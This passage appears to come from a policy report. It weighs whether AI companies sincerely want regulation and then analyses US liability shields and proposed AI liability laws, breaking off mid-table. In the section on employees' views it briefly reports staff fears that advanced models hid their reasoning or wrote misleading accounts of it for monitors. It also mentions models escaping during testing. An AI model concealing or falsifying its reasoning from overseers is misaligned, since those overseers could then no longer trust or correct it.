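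OpenAI's record gives more support to the skeptics. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* points out that Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against SB 1047 in fifteen months. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the industry's policy promises as fickle and links the change to a shift in political power. Altman may have honestly changed his mind, but one would also expect a strategic company to change its position when power shifts in Washington. OpenAI's June request for compulsory testing counts in its favor, because the administration was not offering such a law.

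Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's latest statements are general appeals, which are very weak evidence of sincerity. Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 is stronger evidence because it was a specific bill that would have applied to xAI, although it would also have applied to his competitor OpenAI. Meta has mostly resisted binding rules, so it has made little appeal for regulation to judge.

Anthropic's case is therefore stronger than OpenAI's, but the leaked draft leaves real doubt about how far Anthropic's lobbying follows its chief executive's warnings. The new Congress may not settle this quickly, because as long as a presidential veto is likely, a company can support a strict federal bill with little risk of having to obey it. Until that changes, state bills will remain the better test.

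### What people inside the companies believe

Anonymous employees have less reason than executives to say what investors or regulators want to hear. Mills's sources said they were afraid because some of the most advanced unreleased models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the interviews can't show how common the fear is, but they are good evidence that it exists in private as well as in press releases.

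In the same interviews, employees told Mills they feared that their bosses would choose profit over safety, and several thought those bosses had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and one from OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The reporting supports the claim that people at these companies believe the danger is real, but it casts some doubt on whether the companies would accept a rule that hurt them.

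Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Erickson found the episode suspicious. He wrote in The Alpena News that Coxon had spent no more than four months at Anthropic, and that the first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people whose groups had received money through a fund connected to Tallinn, the Anthropic investor.

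Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the prediction of extinction by 2030 but still values Coxon's post for showing what people at the two companies think. Coxon had worked there for about three years in total, mostly at OpenAI. Erickson's evidence is about how the post spread, so it is little help in judging whether Coxon believed it.

### Escape from ordinary law

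The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout thinks the companies' requests would all move them out of ordinary law and into a system made for them, and that this matters more than the tone of the requests. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she lists a ban on state AI laws, a new federal agency to license large models, and immunity from antitrust law.

Teachout gives three reasons AI companies might want a special regime. First, many of their investors and staff come from the internet industry, which a federal law, Section 230, has long protected from many lawsuits over what users post. Second, people trained in forecasting risks often know little about how the law already deals with danger. Third, immunity could be worth trillions of dollars, and a new regulator is easier to control than an old one. So even someone who truly fears AI might favor a special regime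 out of habit or ignorance.

She would strengthen existing law and add safety statutes. She argues that the threat of lawsuits makes investors reluctant to fund dangerous products, and that state attorneys general and private citizens would keep enforcing the law even if an industry captured the federal regulator.

One reply is that Teachout combines requests from different companies. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, and in November he asked for a federal minimum that would leave existing liability in place. A stronger reply is that lawsuits come after the harm, and the threat of damages would deter too little because a catastrophe could cost far more than a company owns. Teachout also predicts that investors will refuse to fund a company that discloses a risk of destroying civilization. Yet Anthropic sold shares to the public after Amodei had warned openly of catastrophe. She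 could answer that investors bought because they expected liability law to stay weak, which would be a reason to strengthen it. But a stronger liability law would still not give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model before its release.

### Danger as advertising

Other critics think the warnings help sell the product. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction present their own work as supremely important and worthy of enormous investment, while distracting from the damage AI already does. Marx adds in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of escaping AI agents win press coverage and impress investors.

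Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it. Customers may conclude that a system powerful enough to end civilization can also handle everyday tasks such as managing email.

This explains why a company might exaggerate what its models can do, but not why it would ask for inspectors with the power to block them. A company that only wanted to look powerful could just publish impressive test results. Fear also hurts business, as Anthropic's expected warning to investors about a public backlash suggests. These objections don't apply to Serazio's version, because it doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. For the same reason, it can't show that a call for regulation is insincere.

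### Taking the warnings at face value

VandeHei and Allen, by contrast, think the appeals of November 30 may be sincere. They write that the companies that know these models best are asking for limits again, more loudly than before, and that "maybe we should believe them." The accounts of anonymous staff and the companies' own security incidents support that view.

But a reader can believe that executives are afraid without accepting their remedy. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. People can also be sincerely wrong, especially if they work closely with others who share their assumptions. Marcus accepts that the fear inside the companies is real but rejects the forecast that goes with it.

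### Judging the rule apart from its sponsor

Legislators can judge a proposed law without first deciding what Amodei or Altman really wants, because its text is the same whoever proposed it. DuPont had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs, and the ozone layer benefited anyway. Legislators can ask who a rule would protect, what it would cost, whether small companies could comply and who could enforce it. Noah (2026) takes this approach in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, where he rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Even Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, saw possible merit in parts of its draft bill.

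Karpf objects to embedded evaluators by asking who would pay them. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the company's backers matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check. Congress would have to solve that problem even if Amodei's motives were perfect, perhaps by using public money and restricting later employment.

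Motive still matters when a law leaves important details to be decided later. Amodei's November outline would have an agency decide which capabilities require a company to stop, and Anthropic would surely advise that agency. A company that wanted the law only for its own advantage would probably push for thresholds that hurt its competitors. Motive also matters when legislators have to rely on a company's account of its own tests, or want to know whether it would still support the bill if an amendment removed its advantage.

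It matters most for voluntary promises such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, which only the company itself can enforce.

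## How complying with a rule can shield a company from lawsuits

Under the usual American rule, a company that accepts regulation in the hope of fewer lawsuits gets only modest help. Obeying a safety regulation is evidence that the company took care, but a jury can still decide that it should have done more. Judges in New Mexico tell juries that compliance with government rules or industry standards "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive" (NMOneSource, *Ordinary care; evidence*).

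De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* that courts normally treat breaking a rule as negligence in itself, but do not automatically excuse a defendant who complied. For example, a driver who exceeds the speed limit and hits a pedestrian has little defense, but someone who drives at the limit in thick fog may be careless too.

A few states give compliance even less weight. Wittlin reports in *Evidence of Compliance* that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled in late 2023 that manufacturers may not use their compliance as evidence in product liability cases. Legislatures can also give compliance more weight, and the protections they have created differ in what each side must prove.

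| Form of protection | What the company must show | What the injured person must show | What the person can still recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | Nothing, but it may offer compliance as evidence | Negligence or a defective product, and that it caused the harm | Full damages |
| Rebuttable presumption | That it met a standard covering the risk | The same, and that the standard was inadequate or the company misled the regulator | Full damages |
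| Safe harbor | That it met the stated conditions | That it did not really meet them | Nothing on the claims covered; full damages on others |
| Preemption | That the claim would add to a federal requirement | That the company broke the federal requirement itself | Damages for that violation only |
| Damage cap | Usually only that the cap applies | The usual elements, or sometimes only causation | Damages up to the cap, which all victims may have to share |
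| Immunity with a compensation fund | That the law covers its product | An injury on an official list, or causation | A limited payment from the fund, without proving fault |

### Presumptions and safe harbors

In Texas, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard. This presumption is *rebuttable*, meaning an injured person can overcome it by proving that the standard did not adequately protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information.

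The standard also has to cover the danger that caused the injury. Otherwise a company could use a rule about one danger to escape responsibility for another. In 2014 the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption in a case against Kia over an airbag that did not inflate. The car had met a federal crash standard, but the alleged fault was in the airbag's wiring, which the standard did not cover.

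In 1995 Michigan went further and barred most product liability suits over drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, with exceptions for fraud and bribery. The state repealed the law in 2023. ALEC (2009), a group that brings conservative state legislators together with businesses, calls such defenses "powerful tools" for getting companies to meet government standards. That argument is weak for mandatory standards, since a drug company already needs FDA approval to sell its product, but stronger for voluntary standards, which companies could otherwise ignore.

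Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law creates this kind of voluntary safe harbor. A business can defeat a tort claim that poor security led to a data breach by proving that it had and followed a written security program. The program must reasonably conform to a recognized framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Customers can still sue for breach of contract. Several other states have passed similar laws, though some protect companies only from punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant.

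Courts have rarely applied Ohio's law, so it is hard to say whether the promise of protection has made companies more secure. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum. A good framework reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, because a company that meets the conditions gains no further legal protection by doing more.

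### Preemption: catheters, drugs and weedkiller

In 1996, a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel while his doctor was using it to widen a blocked artery. The doctor had inflated it to a pressure of 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of 8. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued the manufacturer. They lost 8–1 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that this ban covers the duties juries enforce in lawsuits as well as the rules state legislatures write.

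The ruling protects only devices that have gone through the FDA's most thorough review, full premarket approval, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices this way. It let another 3,148 onto the market by a quicker route, which mainly checks whether a new device is equivalent to an older one. The Court had refused in 1996 to give devices cleared by that route the same protection from lawsuits.

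A patient can still sue over a fully approved device if the manufacturer broke FDA requirements and state law offers damages for the violation. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that this does not help people whose device met every requirement but was still unsafe. Congress had not given them any federal compensation to replace the right to sue.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, won a similar case over the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. A clinician injected it by a method that can let the drug enter an artery. It did, and Levine lost her forearm to gangrene. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million because the label had not specifically warned about that method, even though the FDA had approved the label. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

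This case differed from Riegel's in two ways. Congress had written a preemption clause for medical devices but none for prescription drugs. FDA rules also allowed a drug company to strengthen a warning before getting approval, so Wyeth could have satisfied both the agency and the jury. The FDA had not carefully weighed the danger and decided against a warning, either. The trial court found that neither the agency nor the company had given more than passing attention to the choice of injection method, despite at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s.

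In 2011 the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs, because their makers have to copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it themselves. A patient's right to sue over a poor warning can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name drug or the generic.

The Court extended the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticides on June 25, 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto, the manufacturer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without such a warning, and Monsanto could not change it without permission. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) reports that experts expected such a ruling to narrow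 the company's liability in tens of thousands of cases.

Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects other companies to use the decision wherever a statute combines federal approval with similar wording. Laws on food and consumer products contain nearly identical language. A short clause forbidding states to add "requirements" can therefore end thousands of lawsuits, even if most legislators thought they were only preventing conflicting state regulations.

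### Damage caps and compensation funds

Private companies hesitated to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. A 1957 government study estimated that such an accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, limited liability for an accident to $560 million, most of which the government would pay.

The industry now provides the money, roughly $16 billion per accident. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the operators of all large reactors in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. If the government classes an accident as extraordinary, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If their losses exceed the limit, Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but they cannot sue the operator for the remainder.

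The largest test so far has been Three Mile Island, where insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, far below the limit. That shows the system can handle a modest accident, but $16 billion might not cover a severe one. The limit also protects careless operators as well as careful ones, so the incentive to run a plant safely has to come mainly from regulators, fellow operators and the fear of losing the reactor.

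The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 replaced most lawsuits with claims to a compensation fund. Parents had brought many suits over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and two of its three American manufacturers had stopped making it. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

Under the act, a family first files a claim in a special federal court. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family has to prove causation. In neither case does it have to prove fault. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

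By 2025 the fund had paid about $5 billion, and routine childhood vaccines had remained available. Families who reject the outcome of their claim can still sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot argue that a safer design was possible. The limit on pain-and-suffering payments has lost more than half its value since 1986 because Congress never linked it to inflation. Families have therefore given up some legal rights and compensation under this arrangement, though they don't have to prove that a large company was at fault to be paid from the fund.

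### Section 230, a shield without a standard

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Unlike a business in Ohio, the website does not have to follow a security framework to be protected, nor does it have to pass an inspection or pay into a fund.

In 1995 an anonymous America Online user posted advertisements for T-shirts that made light of the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received death threats. He complained to the company repeatedly and later sued it for being slow to remove the posts. An appeals court ruled against him in 1997 without considering whether the company had acted reasonably.

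The person who wrote the posts remained liable, but Zeran could not identify them. The law has exceptions, including for federal crimes and intellectual property. Its supporters credit it with letting websites host millions of posts they could not check in advance. But because the protection is the same for careful and careless companies, it gives them no reason to take more care. It also leaves the industry with no safety standard to weaken, so companies lobby to keep the immunity itself.

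### What FAA certification did for Boeing

The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX gave Boeing none of these shields. Federal aviation law describes the agency's standards as minimums and preserves other legal remedies. In 2016, a federal appeals court held in a case about a small Cessna that FAA approval of a design does not alone preempt state product liability claims. At a trial, Boeing could have offered the approval as evidence that the design was reasonable, and victims' families could have responded with evidence of how the company had obtained it.

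Boeing had already tried to get some legal benefit from certifying its own work. After an Asiana Airlines 777 crashed in San Francisco in 2013, the company argued that its delegated powers meant it was acting under a federal officer, which would have let it move passengers' lawsuits from state to federal court. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, finding that Boeing was not acting under a federal officer when it checked its own compliance with federal rules, even with the government's authority.

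The FAA has much better protection from lawsuits. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue the government for negligence over how the agency chose to check aircraft designs. Families of people who died on the 737 MAX therefore had a much stronger claim against Boeing than against the FAA, which had approved the plane.

In November 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for compensating the families of those killed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the families gave up their claims for punitive damages. Only the amount of compensation remained to be decided. Most families reached confidential settlements, and in November 2025 a Chicago jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of one passenger, Shikha Garg.

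A compliance shield might have changed this a great deal. If compliance had been a complete defense, Boeing could have cited the FAA's draft finding that MCAS met the regulations in response to the families. Under a presumption like the one in Texas, the families could have replied that Boeing had withheld information from the FAA.

### One precaution under different rules

Whether a shield makes people safer depends on what a company has to do to get it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of the theory on choosing between lawsuits and regulation. His 1983 paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

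An invented example shows how the second of these interacts with a shield. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that would cost $10 billion. A precaution costing $40 million a year would cut that chance to 0.4 percent. Expected harm, the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost, would fall from $100 million a year to $40 million. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $60 million in expected harm for $40 million.

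But the firm compares only its own costs. The table shows the cost of the precaution plus the damages the firm can expect to pay, in millions of dollars a year, assuming that victims always sue and that the firm meets every other condition of the shield.

| Legal rule | Firm's cost without the precaution | Firm's cost with it | Firm's choice | Expected harm that victims bear themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
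| Full liability | 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 | Takes it | 0 |
| Shield whose rule omits the precaution | 0 | 40 | Skips it | 100 |
| Shield whose rule requires the precaution | 100 | 40 | Takes it | 40 |
| Full liability, but the firm can pay only $5 billion | 50 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Skips it | 50 |
| Shield whose rule requires the precaution, and the firm can pay only $5 billion | 50 | 40 | Takes it | 40 |

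Under full liability, the firm takes the precaution even if no regulator has thought of it. If complying with a poor rule shields the firm from lawsuits, it loses that incentive and saves $40 million a year by leaving the public exposed to $60 million more in expected harm. A good rule restores the incentive, but because the firm is still shielded, it pays nothing to the victims of any accident that still happens.

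The comparison changes if the firm can pay only $5 billion, half of the damage. The precaution then lowers its expected payments by just $30 million, which is less than the $40 million it costs. The shield that requires the precaution works better here, because the firm escapes all $50 million of its expected payments by spending $40 million.

Under full liability, a firm takes this precaution only if it can pay more than about $6.7 billion, while the good shield lowers that threshold to $4 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, finds the same effect in ordinary negligence law, where a company that has taken enough care also owes nothing.

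An agency could get the same result without the shield by requiring the precaution, punishing firms that skip it and leaving liability in place. Victims could then still recover up to $5 billion. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that using regulation and liability together is generally best, unless the threat of lawsuits is either very weak or complete.

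A regulator often cannot tell which firms are most dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all of them. In a numerical example, Shavell imagines parties that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without lawsuits, the best standard makes each of them spend $86.12 on care. If they also face a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit and can pay up to $80,000 in damages, the best standard falls to $70, because the threat of lawsuits leads all but the least dangerous to spend more than that. If complying with the standard fully protected them from lawsuits, they would lose that reason to spend more.

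But if they can pay only $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit, none of them spends more than the standard requires. Shielding them from lawsuits would then do little harm to safety, though victims would still lose their compensation.

The example also shows why a shield gives companies more reason to capture the standard. Suppose the large firm in the table could persuade the regulator to drop the $40 million precaution from the rule. Under full liability, it would gain nothing, since it would take the precaution anyway to avoid paying damages. With a shield, the same change would save it $40 million a year, so it could spend $20 million a year on lobbyists, experts and favorable research and still gain $20 million.

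When complying with a rule shields a company from lawsuits, a jury can no longer make up for a weak rule by holding the company liable after an accident. The company only has to persuade the regulator that the rule is strict enough, and future victims are unlikely to be there to object because nobody knows yet who they will be.

### The case for shields

The most common argument for a shield is that it gives companies certainty. Two juries can reach opposite conclusions about the same design, and a company that sells a product nationally may face different demands in 50 states. Shavell shows that companies may spend too much on care if they fear that courts will misjudge it. In *Riegel*, the Court added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, so it may demand a design that is safer for a few people but less effective for everyone else. This argument is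 most persuasive when an expert agency has weighed the harm to some patients against the benefit to others, as the FDA does in a full review, and much weaker when the agency has hardly considered the danger, as in Levine's case.

A shield can also keep a useful product on the market. The vaccine act is good evidence of this, because manufacturers had already left by the time Congress acted. A warning that companies might leave is much weaker evidence, since any industry that wants protection has reason to give one.

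Insurers find it easier to cover a risk if they know the most they could have to pay. A company with limited assets may buy too little insurance when its liability has no limit. Shavell describes a person with $10,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Full insurance would mostly cover damages that this person could never have paid, so much of the premium would seem wasted. Nuclear law addresses both problems by capping liability and requiring insurance. This can improve safety as well as compensation, but only if insurers can observe how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly.

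Finally, a shield from lawsuits can reward companies for joining a program that the government cannot or will not make compulsory. Responsible Care gave chemical companies few benefits that they would lose by neglecting its codes. Protection from lawsuits would be a more valuable benefit, and a company that failed an inspection could lose it. However, this protection attracts only companies that expect to be sued, and an organization that decides who qualifies may be tempted to be lenient to attract members.

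### The case against shields

Standards can stay the same long after the evidence has changed. Roundup's label is a difficult example because experts disagree about whether its main ingredient, glyphosate, causes cancer. The EPA has consistently concluded that it is unlikely to, and regulators in several other countries agree, but the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as a probable cause in 2015. The majority in Durnell's case thought that reporting duties, EPA monitoring and citizen petitions were enough to keep labels up to date. That may be true if the EPA has the staff and the will to act. But under the ruling, a jury convinced by the evidence of danger could no longer award damages for the missing warning.

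A legislature could reduce this problem by making the shield expire unless the regulator reviews the standard every few years. It could also withdraw protection from a company that learns of a new danger and does not report it. Companies would then be somewhat less certain of their protection, and certainty was their main reason for wanting the shield.

Most shields also move some of the cost of accidents from the company to the people it injures. In the example, even the good rule leaves victims with $40 million a year in expected harm. A fund can compensate victims instead, as one does for people injured by vaccines, but Riegel had no such fund. Preventing accidents and compensating victims are separate goals, and a law can do well at one while neglecting the other.

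Lawsuits also produce information. In *Wyeth*, the Court observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that state lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards". Before a trial, each side can demand the other's internal records and question its employees under oath. Regulators and journalists can later use whatever becomes public. The internal documents that showed why Philip Morris supported regulation became public because American states had sued the tobacco industry.

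Lawsuits are an unreliable way to inform the public because many settle on confidential terms. But when complying with a standard ends a case at the start, the public loses even this limited disclosure, and evidence that the standard was too weak may stay hidden.

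## Liability shields proposed for AI companies

In 2025 and 2026, American legislators considered several bills that would protect AI developers from lawsuits in return for certification, disclosure or a published safety plan. None of these shields was in force in December 2026. California's governor signed SB 813 into law after the bill had lost its shield.

| Proposal | Who gets protection | What the developer has to do | Harm covered | What ends the protection | Status in December 2026 |
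|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball's plan | Developers that opt in | Pass yearly audits by a licensed private body | Harm to anyone from a user's misuse of the model | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence; decertification; loss of the certifier's own license | A proposal in a paper |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Any defendant, if the model was certified | Obtain certification from a private body | Personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct; decertification before the injury | Replaced by later versions |
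| SB 813, as signed | Nobody | | | | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Developers whose products licensed professionals use | Publish technical documentation and keep it current | Errors in a professional's work for a client | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud; outdated documentation | Not passed |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing to train | Publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain causes | Intent or recklessness; failure to publish or follow the protocol | Never left committee |

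### Ball's plan for private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball adapts Clark and Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets, but makes joining voluntary for developers. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when someone else misused its model. It would still be liable for its own conduct, for example if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded strangers. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

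Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. People who lose money to a telephone scam cannot sue the phone company, because the network has too many uses for one firm to answer for all of them. Negligence law depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and Ball thinks almost any human misdeed is a foreseeable use of AI. He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had harmed someone with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if its role was small.

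The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company carries the caller's own words, while a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Ball himself points out that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas a developer could ignore his certifiers and go without the shield. His worry about rich defendants is more convincing, though a legislature could address it by making each company pay only for its own share of the fault.

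### How SB 813 lost its shield

The first version of SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, closely resembled Ball's plan. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. That version would have gone further than Ball's plan by also protecting businesses that used a certified model and by excusing even reckless conduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts a certified driving system into its fleet despite noticing serious safety problems, and one of the cars kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have sued either the company or the developer. Businesses would also have had a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them could make the harm seem intentional.

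AI companies did not lead the campaign for this shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people. Fathom had the clearest private interest, because it hoped to become a certifier and thought only a few organizations would qualify.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the amended bill. The presumption gave developers little extra protection, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless.

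By January 2026, the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included even the presumption. TechNet still opposed the bill, now objecting that it "lacks clear incentives". The objection was reasonable, since a voluntary certificate without legal protection gives a developer little beyond a better reputation.

Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls it a voluntary framework. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). That is close to the usual American rule on compliance. It is also roughly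 what the Consumer Attorneys wanted. They had argued that courts could already give a good standard appropriate weight and should remain free to reject a bad one.

### Disclosure in exchange for protection: the RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. If a radiologist relied on an AI product that missed a tumor, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer, provided the developer had published documents explaining how the product works and where it tends to fail.

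The reasoning is that a professional has the training to judge the product's advice and a duty to do so. This works well when a careful radiologist could have spotted the error, but badly when nobody could have. The bill also bases protection on disclosure rather than quality, so a developer could publish an honest account of a mediocre product and still be protected.

### Illinois's SB 3444 and OpenAI's support

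SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability only for the largest disasters. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under the bill, each developer would have written its own safety protocol. The bill listed subjects for the protocol to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no minimum standard for any of them. It required the developer to follow the protocol only before release, so a company that later stopped monitoring its model could have kept the liability shield unless a court found the lapse reckless. A developer could have skipped both the protocol and the report if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and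 one it had already evaluated.

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill. A company spokesperson had told *Wired* that its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It instead supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

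A month later, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", as quoted in Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). She said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for approval.

Her explanation is partly credible. SB 3444 would have let developers commit to the European Union's rules, or sign a testing agreement with a federal agency, instead of meeting its own requirements. OpenAI had asked California for almost the same thing in August 2025. But the shield was central to the bill, and a supporter could not easily have overlooked it. Developers would have had to publish a protocol and a report to qualify for the shield, and the bill would have required almost nothing else of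 them.

OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit bill. SB 3444 missed its committee deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### Whether the federal drafts leave lawsuits alive

Neither of the main federal drafts of 2026 explicitly shields developers from liability in return for compliance. But both would override some state law, which could also shield them if courts read the wording broadly.

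The draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use and deploy them. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office describes the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new federal standards. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day it violated the safety requirements, but that money would not compensate victims.

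The draft would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the verifier would assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had complied with the law.

The preemption wording suggests that ordinary tort claims would survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and so does not "specifically" regulate AI development. But in *Riegel* the Supreme Court treated the duties behind a jury verdict as state requirements, and a developer could argue that a verdict about how it trained a model regulates development. The word "specifically" makes that argument look weaker here, but with $2 billion at stake, a developer would have reason enough to try it. A clause expressly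 preserving tort claims would make the argument much harder to raise. Losing the three state laws would have little direct effect on victims because, as MultiState points out, none of them lets private citizens sue.

The Senate draft comes from Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

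The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the phrase "duty of care" does not by itself establish whether victims could sue. Injured people might gain a stronger claim than they have now if Congress let them enforce the duty, but they could end up with no claim if only the government could enforce it and the law displaced state tort duties.

On October 7, 2026, Trahan released a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, to clarify developers' liability when their AI agents cause harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. People who never used a model have no contract with its developer and may have to persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes the CLAIM Act as a draft, not a bill before Congress. Trahan's two drafts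 are compatible, since Congress can take rules about AI development away from the states while making it easier for injured people to sue.

### A $2 billion attack

Suppose an attacker uses a certified model to plan a cyberattack on a city's electrical equipment. The resulting fires cause $2 billion in damage to homes and businesses whose owners never used the model. The developer had followed its published safety framework, and the attacker has no money.

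Under the usual rule, the owners and any insurers that had paid their claims could sue the developer. They would have to prove that the developer owed strangers a duty of care, that its safeguards were worse than a reasonable developer's, that such a crime was foreseeable, and that the model made a real difference to the attack. The developer could cite its certificate and framework, but a jury could decide that both were too weak.

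The table shows how each proposal would change this. The last column applies to cases where the developer was careless but did nothing worse, and the victims can prove what the law requires.

| Law | What victims must prove about the developer's conduct | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
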